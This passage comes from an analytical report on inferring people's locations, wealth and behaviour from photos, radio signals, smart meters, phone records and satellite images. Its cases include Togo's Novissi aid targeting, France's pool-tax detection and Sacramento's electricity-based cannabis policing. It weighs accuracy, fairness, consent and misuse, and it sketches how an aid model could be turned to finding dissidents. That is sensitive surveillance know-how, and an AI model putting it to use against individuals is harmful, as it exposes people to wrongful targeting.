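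| Tool | Street scenes: right country, photographer's other images included | Street scenes: right country, photographer's other images removed | Flickr photos: within 1 km, included | Flickr photos: within 1 km, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLONK (specialised) | 74% | 47% | not tested | not tested |
| GeoRanker (specialised) | 71% | 48% | 33% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (general) | 66% | 66% | 24% | 24% |
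| GPT-6.1 Sol (general) | 58% | 58% | 17% | 17% |

Part of GeoRanker's fall on the Flickr photos came from removing test photos that were in its database. When Jiang and his colleagues removed these and enough random photos to match the size of the reduced database, it scored 25%. The remaining drop to 12% therefore came from losing the photographers' other images.

The general models used no reference photos, so their scores do not change. Their makers may have trained them on some of the same public images, but outsiders can't check. For a stranger with no other photos in a database, the greater risk is now a general model that anyone can use. A correct location matters most when the photo shows a view from the person's home.

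### Wi-Fi, gait, heat and electricity use

Most research on Wi-Fi signals and gait has tried to recognise individuals, which requires an earlier recording of the same person. Guessing an attribute, such as whether someone is poor, requires only recordings of other people whose wealth is known.

People's body shapes and movements change the radio waves that reach a receiver in ways that differ from person to person. Zhao, Li and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a purpose-built radio to pick the right person out of 100 about 83% of the time (*Through-Wall Human Pose Estimation Using Radio Signals*, 2018). Todt, Morsbach and Strufe reached nearly 100% with 197 volunteers, using the unencrypted signals that ordinary Wi-Fi devices send to a router (*BFId*, 2025). Both methods can identify only people who have already been recorded, as the participants had agreed to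 be, and identification is harder in a crowded café than in a laboratory. Comcast offers American customers a feature that detects movement at home from changes in Wi-Fi signals, but it does not identify who is moving.

Gait recognition, which recognises people by how they walk, is less accurate outside the laboratory. *OpenGait* (Fan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) tested one method on several collections of video. In a laboratory collection of 124 people, the method found the right person about 98% of the time, but only about 77% of the time when the walkers had put on a coat. On supermarket footage from a collection of 4,000 people, it was right about 65% of the time. Later methods have done better. The person does not have to cooperate, but the camera operator needs earlier footage of them, with a name attached if the aim is to identify them.

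Thermal cameras record the heat of surfaces and cannot see through walls. Laboratory work has concentrated on matching thermal images of faces to ordinary photographs, which again requires a photograph of the same person. *A Large-Scale, Time-Synchronized Visible and Thermal Face Dataset* (Poster and colleagues, 2021) contains recordings of 395 volunteers for this purpose. In the best-known use on a home, US federal agents found in 1992 that part of Danny Kyllo's roof and one wall were unusually warm, and inferred that lamps for growing marijuana were inside. They were right, but they also had informants' tips and his electricity bills. A warm wall alone could equally mean poor insulation.

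Electricity meters offer the strongest evidence from real homes. Beckel, Sadamori and colleagues (2014), in *Revealing household characteristics from smart meter data*, used half-hourly readings from 4,232 Irish households over a year and a half. They estimated characteristics of the residents, the dwelling and its appliances, and were right more than 70% of the time for many of these and more than 80% for some. As with the votes in Gilbert, Arizona, these figures mean little unless we know how often the most common answer would be right. The Irish households had joined a trial and answered questionnaires, but a supplier could apply the finished model to all its other customers without asking them or having labelled data from their homes. Some utilities have already passed meter data to the police.

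## Selecting aid recipients by inferred poverty

An aid programme that cannot pay everyone needs a rule for choosing recipients, and any rule leaves out some of the people it was meant for. Whether to base that rule on satellite images or phone records depends on whom the aid is for, which other rules the agency could apply in time, which mistakes do the most harm and whether people can contest a refusal. Togo used both in 2020 in an emergency programme called Novissi.

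### Whom the aid is for

Novissi (the Ewé word for solidarity) began in April 2020, when a lockdown stopped many people from working. The government had no register of poor households, and its last census, from 2011, included no data on wealth. It had a recent list of voters, with their occupations and home areas. Informal workers in and around the capital, Lomé, could apply by dialling a code on any phone. About 510,000 people received mobile money payments of $22.50 a month for women and $20 for men.

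Later that year the government and its partner, the charity GiveDirectly, wanted to reach the poorest people in the countryside. The first rule, which put informal workers first, would have been poorly suited to this. In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) simulated a national programme that could pay 29% of people. The rule would have missed 76% of the poorest 29%, compared with 71% for a random draw. This result does not show that the rule was wrong for the first phase, which was meant for people who had lost their work.

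Phone records reflect long-run wealth much better than sudden hardship, so after a flood, a list of phones that were in the flooded area may be more useful than any estimate of wealth.

### How Togo chose rural recipients

The rural phase combined satellite and phone data:

1. The researchers took a wealth map made largely from satellite images, averaged it over each of Togo's 397 cantons, weighted by population, and gave the government a ranking. The government made the 100 poorest cantons eligible.
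2. In September 2020, surveyors telephoned 8,915 subscribers who seemed to live in those cantons and asked about their households. A formula turned 12 of the answers into an estimate of consumption. Such a formula is called a proxy means test.
3. A model learned to predict this estimate from about a thousand features of each person's phone use.
4. The researchers applied the model to every subscriber of Togo's two phone networks.
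5. From November, people with a voter card from an eligible canton could register by phone. The budget covered 29% of them, so the programme paid those with the lowest scores.

According to *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo* (2021), successful applicants received five monthly payments, starting immediately after registration.

### Comparing the model with the real alternatives

The table shows how well different rules would have found the poorest 29%. The rural columns use consumption estimates from the telephone survey. The national columns use a survey from 2018 and 2019 that measured consumption in person.

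| Rule | Rural AUC | Rural exclusion error | National AUC | National exclusion error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone model | 0.70 | 53% | 0.73 | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures | 0.64 | 61% | 0.66 | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 0.59 | 67% | 0.68 | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 0.57 | 68% | 0.63 | 60% |
| Farm workers first | 0.61 | 59% | 0.69 | 48% |
| Informal workers first | 0.45 | 78% | 0.46 | 76% |
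| Random draw | 0.50 | 70% | 0.50 | 71% |
| Ten-question poverty score | no data | no data | 0.81 | 40% |
| Proxy means test | no data | no data | 0.85 | 37% |

In the rural test, the phone model had an exclusion error of 53%, compared with 59% to 78% for the other rules the government could have applied. Using it reached 8 more of every 100 people in the poorest group than paying everyone in the poorest prefectures would have. In the national simulation, however, paying farm workers first did slightly better than the phone model.

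The questionnaires in the last two rows were more accurate, but Togo could not have visited every household during a pandemic. The questionnaire's AUC of 0.85 is best compared with the phone model's national 0.73, because the rural 0.70 comes from a different population and reference measure. The 0.85 is also an upper bound, since the researchers fitted and tested the questionnaire on the same survey, and such formulas lose accuracy as they age. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (Yamin, 2026) cites averages for basic proxy means tests in nine African countries. The tests missed 72% of poor people (the exclusion error), and 37% of the people they selected were not poor. On those averages, the tests selected fewer than half as many people as were poor, which is expected when predictions shrink towards the average and the programme uses a fixed poverty line.

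The rural figures may overstate the phone model's accuracy. The model was tested against estimates from a formula that explained 48% of the variation in consumption nationally and gave an important role to the household's prefecture. The phone model relied heavily on where people made their calls. A version with only location features had a correlation of 0.35 with the estimates, compared with 0.41 for the full model. Some of the model's measured accuracy may therefore have come from inferring the prefecture. The formula's use of prefecture would also make the rule of paying the poorest prefectures look more accurate. But location also predicted measured consumption in the national survey, with a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.46 for all features.

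The team also tested how the method would have performed without a fresh survey. When the model or the phone records were about 18 months old, precision fell by 10% to 14%, which means five to seven fewer correct selections for every 100 people selected. That loss is nearly as large as the model's gain over choosing by area. Also, 21% of the phone numbers in the 2020 survey had not been on the network in 2019, so their owners would have had no score. An agency that cannot pay for a new survey before each round would probably do as well by choosing recipients by area.

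In *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised trial of Novissi and found that people who received its payments had better food security and mental health and considered themselves better off. The researchers did not get similar results when they estimated the effects from phone records, so an agency still needs a survey to find out whether its aid works.

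### People who never reached the algorithm

The 53% exclusion error covers only people who had a phone and a score. Applicants had to meet five other conditions before the model affected whether they received aid. The table starts with 1,000 poor adults in the eligible cantons and multiplies the pass rates for the five conditions and the model, as if they were independent.

| Condition | Share who meet it | People left |
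|---|---|---|
| Has a voter card | 87% | 870 |
| Owns a phone | 65% | 566 |
| Used the SIM card recently enough to have a score | 85% | 481 |
| Tries to register | 40% | 192 |
| Completes the registration | 72% | 138 |
| Model selects them | 47% | 65 |

About 7% of the poor remain, but several of the shares are uncertain. The 85%, for example, is the midpoint of a range from 72% to 97%. Using the lowest figure for every condition gives under 4%, and using the highest gives about 13%.

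The true share is higher than 7% because the conditions overlap. Someone without a voter card is also more likely to lack a phone, and multiplying the separate rates excludes that person twice. The 40% who tried to register is a share of all voters in the eligible cantons, including those without phones, so it already reflects part of the phone condition. Aiken and colleagues used the telephone survey to follow the same people from one condition to the next. The model selected 61% of those among the poorest 29% who had a voter card and managed to register, compared with 47% of all poor respondents. The poor people who registered may have been those whose phone use made them easiest for the model to identify as poor.

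Dropping the separate phone condition and using 61% gives

0.87 × 0.40 × 0.72 × 0.61 ≈ 15%,

or about 11% if 27% of those who registered had no score, which is the paper's highest estimate. Both figures remain rough. The first three shares describe all adults or all applicants, and a telephone survey cannot follow people who have no phone.

Even a perfect model would have reached only about 25% of the poor, because only that share had registered. Registering took four attempts on average. With twice as many applications, the programme could have reached more poor people than with a perfect model, though it would have needed more money to pay them.

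Rural women faced the largest barrier, because 33% of them owned a phone, compared with 71% of rural men. People could share a handset if each had a SIM card linked to their own voter card, but a woman who bought a SIM card to apply had no calling history and so no score.

### Ethnic groups and fairness

To test for ethnic bias, the Novissi researchers compared the share of each group that a rule would select with the share that belonged to the poorest 29%. If 40% of a group's households are that poor and the rule selects 35%, the group is underrepresented by five percentage points. The researchers also checked whether the phone model consistently ranked members of some groups as richer than they were. They found only small differences between ethnic groups, and the phone model did not wrongly exclude any group on a significant scale. Women who headed households did not fare systematically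 worse than men. Choosing recipients by area produced the largest imbalances, because ethnic groups tend to live in different places.

This result covers only the 4,171 households in the national survey whose phone numbers matched the phone records. Households that gave no number were poorer, consuming $1.75 a day per person compared with $2.56. A group with few phones could pass the test and still receive very little. Equal shares can also hide mistakes within a group, as with towns and countryside.

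Leaving ethnicity out of the data does not guarantee equal treatment, because a model can infer much of it from where people live and where they call. None of the rules in the study gave every group its exact share.

### Nigeria and the value of complete coverage

Nigeria's government also wanted to send emergency payments in 2020 but had reliable poverty figures only for its 37 states. *Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps* (Smythe and Blumenstock, 2022) tested whether a map like the one used in Togo could be used to choose among the country's 8,808 wards. The simulated rule paid every household in the selected wards and none elsewhere. A survey of 22,110 households, which was not used to make the map, showed how many of those who would have been paid were poor.

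The map had an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.81 for the latest Demographic and Health Survey. A rule based on the true average wealth of each ward would have reached only 0.93, because even the poorest wards contain some households that are not poor.

The map did better because it covered more wards. The Demographic and Health Survey had visited only 13.8% of them, so the simulation had to fill in the rest. In the wards it had visited, the survey also reached 0.87. Smythe and Blumenstock found the map about equally accurate in wards with and without survey data, though less accurate in very remote areas.

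If the programme paid 7.3 million people, equal to a tenth of Nigeria's poor, about 6.75 million recipients would be poor with the map, compared with 5.79 million with the survey. Using the map would cut payments to people who were not poor by 62%, but it would cut the number of poor people left out by only 1.4%, because the budget would be too small to pay most of them.

Choosing by ward also affected language groups unequally. Even a rule based on the true figures would have given Hausa speakers more than their share and Igbo speakers less. Households headed by women received less than their share under every rule. These gaps were about the same size whether wards were chosen using the map or the survey.

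The government chose the map for a programme that began making payments in January 2021 and eventually reached a million recipients. The programme was for the urban poor, so the national scores, which partly reflect the gap between towns and countryside, are a limited guide to how well it worked.

### When a questionnaire pays for itself

*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) compares satellite data and questionnaires by how much money each would save. It calculates the annual cost of cutting the share of Togo's population in extreme poverty (then defined as living on less than $2.15 a day) to 1%, with each household receiving an amount based on what the government could observe about it.

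With satellite embeddings alone, the programme cost 24% less than paying everyone the same amount and 18% more than with survey data on each household. If the version with survey data costs 100, the satellite version costs 118 and uniform payments about 155, so satellite embeddings provide roughly two thirds of the saving that survey data does. Using both cost 6% less than using survey data alone.

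The questionnaire itself would add $16 million, at about $8 per household, and save $272 million in payments, so it is clearly worth the money for a large programme. It may not be worthwhile for a small emergency programme such as rural Novissi, which had about $4 million for 154,238 registrants. If each registrant had come from a different household, visiting them all at the same price would have used 31% of the budget.

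An agency using the satellite version would also need to know exactly where every recipient lives, because the researchers matched each surveyed household to an embedding by its coordinates. Novissi had only the canton on a person's voter card and the phone masts that carried their calls. The 24% is also slightly optimistic, because the team tried seven sets of satellite features before choosing one.

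### Surveying only the doubtful places

An agency does not have to choose between a map and a survey for the whole country. Pettersson and colleagues, whose wealth estimates for African neighbourhoods came with wide ranges of uncertainty, propose a method called SAFE (Screen And Follow up with Error control) that uses those ranges to decide where to send surveyors:

1. The agency sets an eligibility line and the largest share of eligible neighbourhoods it is willing to miss, such as 5%.
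2. It takes a small, recent survey and measures how far the model's ranges miss the surveyed values. It then adjusts the ranges until they respect that limit.
3. Neighbourhoods whose whole range lies above the line get nothing.
4. Those whose whole range lies below a second, separately adjusted limit receive aid without a visit.
5. Surveyors visit the rest, and the agency pays those that turn out to be eligible.

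A stricter second limit requires the agency to make more survey visits but reduces payments to ineligible neighbourhoods. SAFE uses the value that delivers the most aid per eligible recipient. In a related test, the researchers let the model leave doubtful neighbourhoods unclassified. It could then classify 69% of all neighbourhoods, wrongly placing 5% of those on each side of the line.

In simulations for 17 countries, SAFE delivered more aid per eligible recipient than either paying or surveying every neighbourhood. The size of this advantage depends on the simulated budget, which was exactly enough to survey the whole country, so a full survey would have left no money for aid. With ten times the budget, a full survey would use a tenth of it, and no method could deliver more than about 11% extra aid compared with a full survey. SAFE is most useful when surveys are expensive compared with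 the aid, as in Novissi.

The limit on missed neighbourhoods is subject to the same conditions as the model's ranges, so one region or ethnic group could have far more than 5% of its eligible neighbourhoods missed. The limit does not cover poor families in neighbourhoods above the line.

Uncertainty also affects how much to pay each household. A programme that pays more to households with larger predicted shortfalls will spend much of its money where the prediction is wrong, because the most extreme predictions partly reflect noise. Yamin proposes moving each estimate towards the typical household before setting payments, with the largest adjustments for the least certain estimates. In simulations for nine African countries, this reached about 1.8 times as many poor people as the usual method on the same budget. It also matched the usual method's reduction in the average poverty gap with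 6.7% less spending.

### Consent and appeals

Aiken and colleagues asked the people they surveyed in Togo for consent before linking their answers to their phone records. The model then scored millions of other subscribers, most of whom had never spoken to the researchers. Kahn, Pere and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy*, studied what rural Togolese thought of such uses of phone data. Two members of the team had also worked on Novissi's phone model.

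The team's first attempts showed that a simple request for consent would have meant little. In telephone interviews, some people believed that the records included the content of their calls and texts. The team then made picture cards of the data, which people understood, but many still could not imagine how anyone might use phone records to help or harm people. The interviewers had to describe specific uses before people could judge them.

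In early 2023 researchers interviewed 32 people in three villages about privacy. Fifteen of them had received Novissi payments. People most wanted to keep their finances private, mainly from those close to them. Fourteen spoke of shame. One woman had been unable to feed her family for three days and had told only her brother-in-law. Nine feared jealousy if others learned they were doing well, sometimes because a neighbour might use witchcraft against them. Six worried about losing control over their money, for instance to a spouse. Seven said sharing the same facts with a distant body such as the government did not worry them in the same way.

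These answers don't amount to consent to the model. Many interviewees at first thought that the researchers belonged to Novissi, which may have made them view the government's use of data more favourably. Few people in the villages would have known what else a government could do with such scores. Still, the interviews point to a risk that specialists concerned with state surveillance may overlook. Publishing a list of recipients, or sending a payment notice to a shared phone, could reveal to a family or village what the interviewees were trying to hide.

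Rejected applicants received a text message stating that they were not eligible at that time. If a questionnaire overstates someone's wealth, they can point to a wrong answer about a roof or a motorcycle. Someone from a low-spending household with a high phone score has nothing comparable to correct, because the score combines about a thousand features. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* presents this opacity as an advantage because people cannot easily manipulate a rule they do not understand, but they cannot easily contest such a rule either.

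An agency could let rejected applicants ask for a household visit. If a fifth of the roughly 110,000 people whom rural Novissi turned down had done so, visits at $8 each would have cost about $175,000, or 4% of the budget. Visits to scattered households would cost more, and the agency would also have to reserve money for successful appeals. The visitor would need the authority to consider facts that no formula includes, such as a failed harvest or a recent death.

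### Paying everyone

Universal payments avoid scores, refusals and the shame of being on a list of the poor. The case for them is strongest where most people are poor. In the survey of Togo's eligible cantons, 76% of people fell below the international poverty line of $1.90 a day. The phone model wrongly placed some recipients in the poorest 29%. Even if they were a random selection of the people outside that group, about 82% of all recipients would have been below the poverty line, compared with 76% if everyone had been paid. By this measure the model made little difference, and its value was in finding the poorest people among the poor.

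Selection can also damage relations between neighbours. Yamin cites research in Indonesia that found lower participation in community groups and more crime in places where more cash went to ineligible households. This association does not prove that the payments were the cause.

The main argument against universal payments is their cost. Sahoo and colleagues estimate that cutting extreme poverty to 1% across 34 countries, which have about three quarters of the world's extreme poor, would cost $211 billion a year with payments based on household surveys. Uniform payments, set separately for each country, would cost about $370 billion. In some of the poorest countries, the two approaches cost almost the same because nearly everyone needs the money.

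Splitting a fixed budget among everyone makes each payment small. Aiken and colleagues compared universal payments with several rules for selecting recipients, using a formula that values consumption of *y* dollars a day at −1/(2*y*²). Under this formula, raising one person from $1 to $2 a day is worth more than five times as much as raising another from $2 to $3. Every selection rule they tested did better than paying everyone, as long as the programme paid the right share of people.

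Under universal payments, people would also still have needed a voter card, a phone and a successful registration to receive money from Novissi. The programme's $4 million came to $26 for each registrant, or $89 for each of the 29% selected. By the estimates above, paying every registrant would have given $26 to about 25% of the poorest adults, while selecting by phone data gave $89 to between 11% and 15% of them. Selection therefore gave the poorest adults one and a half to two times as much money in total, but left out roughly half of those who had registered.

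## Judging uses in policing, taxation and migration control

Aid agencies use inferences to decide whom to pay. Tax offices, police forces and border agencies use them to decide whom to bill, visit or stop, so people can lose money, privacy or liberty when an inference is wrong. Warnings about such uses often fail to separate what agencies have done from what they could do. A use counts as documented here if a court, a parliament, the agency itself or detailed reporting shows that an agency acted on an inference. Official records cover the French and Californian cases below well. Much of the evidence on migration control comes from journalists, and the work on brick kilns documents that kilns were detected but not what followed.

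### Undeclared swimming pools in France

In France, a private pool that is fixed to the ground raises the owner's property tax, and owners must declare it. In autumn 2021 the tax authority, the Direction générale des finances publiques (DGFiP), began testing a system called Foncier innovant in nine departments. A 2025 report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, describes the steps:

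1. The national mapping institute photographs the whole country from aircraft every three years, at a resolution of 25 centimetres. Anyone can view the photographs online.
2. Software outlines the pools.
3. A program compares the outlines with owners' declarations and lists the mismatches.
4. A tax official checks each mismatch.
5. If a pool appears to be undeclared, the authority asks the owner to declare it.

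The trial found more than 20,000 undeclared pools and brought in €10 million, or about €500 per pool. The DGFiP extended the system to all of mainland France in autumn 2022. By June 2023 it had contacted more than 120,000 owners, and it expected another €40 million from them. An owner could owe up to four times the year's property tax on the pool, and a late declaration could add a fine of €150.

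More than 60% of the software's detections were wrong. It mistook farm tarpaulins and solar panels for pools or roofs, and sometimes assigned a pool to a neighbour whose house was closer. The DGFiP chose a setting that produced this many errors because a stricter one would have missed more untaxed pools. If the same error rate applied nationally, officials would have had to examine about 300,000 detections to find 120,000 owners to contact.

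This precision of under 40% is not much better than the 30% calculated earlier for a map of minority settlements, but the mistakes do far less harm. A false detection wastes some of an official's time, and the owner usually never hears about it. Even a real pool is taxable only if it cannot be moved without demolishing it, which a photograph may not show, so officials often have to discuss the case with the owner. The deputies also noted that some owners had acted in good faith, because builders had told them that the pool would not be taxed.

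The project had cost €31 million by the end of 2024, less than the €50 million expected from the trial and the first national campaign. But in a text published by the Assemblée nationale, a deputy called the trial unconvincing and pointed out that the contractor, Capgemini, used Google to store data and a subcontractor in Madagascar to process it.

The system is still running, and since 2024 the DGFiP has been extending it, one third of the country at a time, to all undeclared buildings and to updating the land register's maps. It delayed the launch in the overseas departments until the software could distinguish blue roofs from pools. The number of land-register surveyors fell from 1,156 in 2015 to 816 in 2025. In a later report, the Assemblée nationale argues that the authority overestimated what AI would bring in and used those estimates to justify excessive staff cuts. The report covers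 tax enforcement in general, but staff cuts matter a great deal for this system because it relies on officials to reject most of its detections.

### Electricity records and cannabis in Sacramento

From about 2014, police in Sacramento, California, used electricity records from the Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD), a public utility, to look for homes where people were growing cannabis illegally. Indoor growers typically run strong lamps for 18 hours a day while the plants are young and 12 hours a day once they mature. The City of Sacramento (2025) described the practice while defending it in court. About every three months, a police employee asked SMUD for all homes in a series of zip codes that had used at least 2,800 kilowatt-hours in the previous month. SMUD then picked out those within the city whose use followed a 12-hour or 18-hour pattern.

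Customers who used less than 8,000 kilowatt-hours usually received a letter giving them 30 days to correct any violation. For heavier users, or people the police had dealt with before, officers investigated further and applied for a search warrant if they found enough evidence.

According to lawyers at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued on behalf of residents, the threshold was 7,000 kilowatt-hours in 2014. The city said it was lowered because growers were using more efficient equipment, but a lower threshold also flags more innocent people. The lawsuit put a typical household's use at under 1,500 kilowatt-hours, KPBS (2022) reported. Air conditioning, a heat pump or a large house can push it much higher, and one SMUD analyst admitted to using 3,500 in the previous month.

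SMUD passed police more than 33,000 tips. According to the city's brief, nearly 97% of investigations into illegal growing began with SMUD's data. That figure shows how much the police relied on the data, but not how often the data were right. Calculating an error rate would require knowing how many flagged homes officers checked and in how many of those they found illegal plants.

Some tips were certainly wrong. Alfonso Nguyen, a college counsellor who uses a wheelchair, needs more electricity than average because of a spinal injury. By Nguyen's account in EFF's *Asian American Liberation Network v. SMUD, et al*, sheriff's deputies came to the house twice. The first time, they pushed the door open and moved the wheelchair aside to search the home without a warrant. The second time, they said that SMUD had reported high electricity use, accused Nguyen of growing cannabis and threatened an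 arrest. The city's procedure of sending letters first didn't apply to these deputies because they worked for the county, and a utility can't control how each agency that receives its list treats the people on it.

EFF also alleged that the programme targeted Asian households. It reported that the city imposed nearly $100 million in fines in two years, more than 85% of them on property owners of Asian descent. According to EFF, a SMUD analyst avoided searching homes in a mostly white neighbourhood, and a police official removed non-Asian names from a list before passing it on. SMUD staff described one home as suspicious because it was "4k, Asian", and police sent letters only in English and Chinese.

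SMUD's *Opposition to Petitioners' Verified Writ of Mandate* (2025) disputed this. It argued that one email exchange began with a tip that described the suspects as Asian, that a text message was undated and possibly not genuine, and that nothing showed SMUD helped choose the names. It added that the plaintiffs' own expert had conceded that meter data cannot reveal race.

Despite the expert's concession, someone reading the lists could have targeted Asian customers, because the lists also contained names, which are a much better clue to ethnicity than electricity use. The city stated that an employee now removes the names before officers receive the list, but that procedure has been in place only since July 2023, and the disputed list dates from 2018. The 85% does not prove targeting, since it covers only the last step. A better test would compare the share of Asian customers among the homes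 SMUD flagged, the homes police investigated and the owners the city fined. A sharp rise between two steps would suggest that people had chosen by ethnicity, unless officers had also found illegal plants more often in those homes.

The court did not decide this question. The residents' petition made two legal claims, neither for discrimination. According to the Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026), two residents won against SMUD under a state law that requires utilities to keep customers' data confidential, but lost their claim that the searches violated the state constitution. The Asian American Liberation Network, the community group that had joined them, lacked standing to sue, and the city and its police chief won on both claims.

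SMUD had relied on an exception that lets it share data with police for an ongoing investigation. In a passage quoted by EFF, the court held that regular requests for whole zip codes, without any report of a crime, did not qualify. It ordered SMUD to stop supplying such lists, but SMUD can still share a particular suspect's records with police. The police had made no zip-code requests since November 2024, a year before the ruling.

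Stopping the programme took more than four years. Before suing, the residents wrote to SMUD and received no reply. In its *Motion for Attorney's Fees and Costs* (2026), EFF describes nearly 100,000 pages of evidence and requests about $2.09 million in fees, including a 50% increase on the lawyers' normal rates. Few people who receive a warning letter could bring such a case.

### Border and immigration agencies

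Less is known about how border and immigration agencies use remote observation. In June 2025, US Customs and Border Protection confirmed that it had flown Predator drones over Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. It said the drones were supporting officers, not monitoring the protests. The flights show that the agency observed the city from the air, but they do not by themselves show that it used the footage to identify protesters, as many people feared.

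Agencies can use phone locations bought from data brokers to make inferences about individuals. In September 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was buying access to a tool that tracks hundreds of millions of phones. With such data, an analyst can list the phones that were at a workplace or a church and trace each one to its overnight location, which is usually the owner's home. The data do not record immigration status. A phone seen every morning where day labourers wait for work may belong to someone without papers, a legal resident or a citizen, and the owner may work nearby rather than be a day labourer. In 2023, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that ICE and two other agencies had used bought location data without completing legally required privacy reviews.

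Cushing's *Probable cause* describes a September 2026 investigation by 404 Media into secretive Border Patrol units. The units analysed Americans' financial activity and other data to infer which drivers might be worth searching. They passed the results to local police, who pulled over drivers they did not suspect of any specific crime. To measure how often the inferences were right, an auditor would need to know how many of these stops led to a search and how many searches found anything illegal. The drivers are unlikely to ask for these figures, because the police can present the encounter as an ordinary traffic stop.

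Cameras that read licence plates raise a similar problem, since a city can use them to record where cars have been. Nishar and Crocker (2026), in *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling*, report that a California court dismissed a case about warrantless police searches of San Jose's records. EFF helped bring the case for SIREN, an immigrant-rights group, and CAIR California, a Muslim civil-rights group. It is reasonable to fear that immigration officers will use a city's plate records, but this lawsuit concerned the city's own searches.

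### Brick kilns and bonded labour

In South Asia, many brick workers take an advance from a kiln owner and must stay until they have paid it off, which can become bonded labour. Kilns are easy to recognise from above because many are ovals more than 100 metres long with a chimney in the middle. In 2018, researchers led from the University of Nottingham counted kilns in a sample of satellite images and estimated a total of about 55,000 across Pakistan, northern India, Nepal and Bangladesh. In 2021, a team including Burke, whose review of satellite methods is mentioned earlier, mapped Bangladesh's kilns using a detector with 88.7% precision.

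These studies located kilns, not bonded workers. If 88.7% of the sites on a map were kilns, and a fifth of kilns used bonded labour but looked like the others, only about 18% of the sites would be kilns with bonded workers (0.887 × 0.20). A perfect kiln detector would raise that to only 20%. The debt exists in an account book or a spoken agreement, so an inspector has to talk to the workers, preferably away from the owner.

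The same map is much stronger evidence of a different offence, because Bangladeshi law prohibits kilns within a kilometre of a school and a map that locates both accurately shows the violation directly. The 2021 study found that 77% of kilns were within that distance. Enforcement can still hurt the people it should help, because workers may lose their wages and housing when a kiln closes. The studies show that inspectors could use such maps to plan visits, but they did not measure whether doing so freed anyone.

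### Questions for an assessor

| Question | French pools | Sacramento electricity | Phone and financial data in immigration control | Brick kilns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the detected object itself unlawful? | No, but failing to declare it is, and tax records show this | No, high use is lawful and only a proxy for growing cannabis | No, movements and payments are only proxies | A kiln too near a school is; for bonded labour, a kiln is only a proxy |
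| Does a person check before the agency acts? | Yes, every case | Officers sometimes investigated first, but many homes first got a letter | An officer decides, by a standard the public can't examine | An inspector would have to visit |
| Can the target contest it? | Yes, by replying to the tax office | After a letter or a visit; ending the programme took a lawsuit | Rarely, as few people learn why officers chose them | The owner can, during an inspection |
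| Was the data collected for this purpose? | No, for mapping | No, for billing and managing demand | No, mostly for commercial purposes | No, for general sale and mapping |

The last row does not distinguish the cases, because in each one the data were collected for another purpose. What people could have expected, and whether they could refuse, matters more. Anyone can see the French photographs, and pool owners already have to declare their pools. SMUD argued that its customers had consented through its privacy policy and could ask for an analogue meter. That cost about $145 plus $14 a month, and only about 700 customers had such meters, compared with some 750,000 smart meters. Because so few customers used this option, its existence is weak evidence that the rest consented.

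To test whether an object is a proxy for wrongdoing, an assessor can imagine a perfect detector and ask how many of the people it flagged would have done nothing wrong. Almost none of those flagged for undeclared pools would be innocent, but most of those flagged for high electricity use could be. Measuring electricity use more accurately would not fix this.

Human review protects people only if the reviewer can get evidence that could prove the detection wrong, and can do so without causing harm. A tax official can see from a photograph that a detected object is only a tarpaulin. An officer outside a closed house often cannot tell whether lamps, a heat pump or medical equipment is using the power, and has to knock on the door to check. In Nguyen's case, the check itself caused the harm. An assessor should therefore count the people an agency checks and clears, as well as those it wrongly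 fines or arrests.

### Turning an aid system to control

Critics of programmes such as Togo's Novissi worry that a government could use the same system to find opponents or migrants. That would require suitable data, new labels, access and the authority to act.

A government that wanted to find dissidents this way could use much the same data. The roughly one thousand features that described each subscriber's phone use in Togo were not specific to poverty, and satellite embeddings are just as general. The government would need new labels, because a model trained to predict consumption does not single out dissidents. It would need at least a few hundred known cases, perhaps from arrest records, and the model would then find people who resemble those the police had already arrested. The model would probably make many mistakes. In Rwanda, a model choosing the poorest 5% of subscribers would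 have been correct about one time in five, and political opponents may be rarer and have less distinctive phone habits.

Access and authority differ more from country to country. Togo's phone companies shared records for an emergency programme, and police would need a separate way to get them. An aid programme may set a precedent for sharing call records where a security service can't already demand them, but where it can, the programme mainly adds expertise and a working example. An agency can have authority under a law or simply because no one is able to stop it.

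Sacramento is a documented case of this kind of conversion, though its data was not first collected for aid. SMUD installed its smart meters between 2009 and 2011 to manage demand and detect faults, and its staff also searched the readings for signs of power theft. The police needed no labelled examples, because they already knew how long growers ran their lamps. To get the data, they needed only a form that SMUD had printed in advance. The court's order removed SMUD's authority to hand over the lists, but the meters still record the same data, so a new law could bring the programme back.

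Data can be put to a different use without a new model if someone else obtains it, as when an armed group reads a published map of new shelters. The best-documented case involved a list of aid recipients. Human Rights Watch reported in June 2021 that Bangladesh had given Myanmar personal details of at least 830,000 Rohingya refugees so that Myanmar could assess them for return. The UN refugee agency had collected the details jointly with Bangladesh while registering people for aid. The agency said it had asked refugees for consent to share them, but most of those Human Rights Watch interviewed said nobody had told them the data would go to Myanmar.

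Those records contained names, photographs and fingerprints that refugees had provided in person, so the case is not evidence that anyone has repurposed an inference from images or phone use. No comparable public case exists for a poverty map or a phone model built for aid. This is limited reassurance, since few such programmes have run and a security service would have little reason to disclose that it had repurposed one. But it suggests that lists of personal details are the more immediate danger. A hostile government could use a list of names and phone numbers the day it obtained it, while a poverty model would first need new labels and would then be wrong about many of the people it picked out.

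## Limiting what images, maps and models disclose

Developers of satellite models and privacy scholars disagree about whether images that show no identifiable person need protection, though both agree that a list of refugees' names does.

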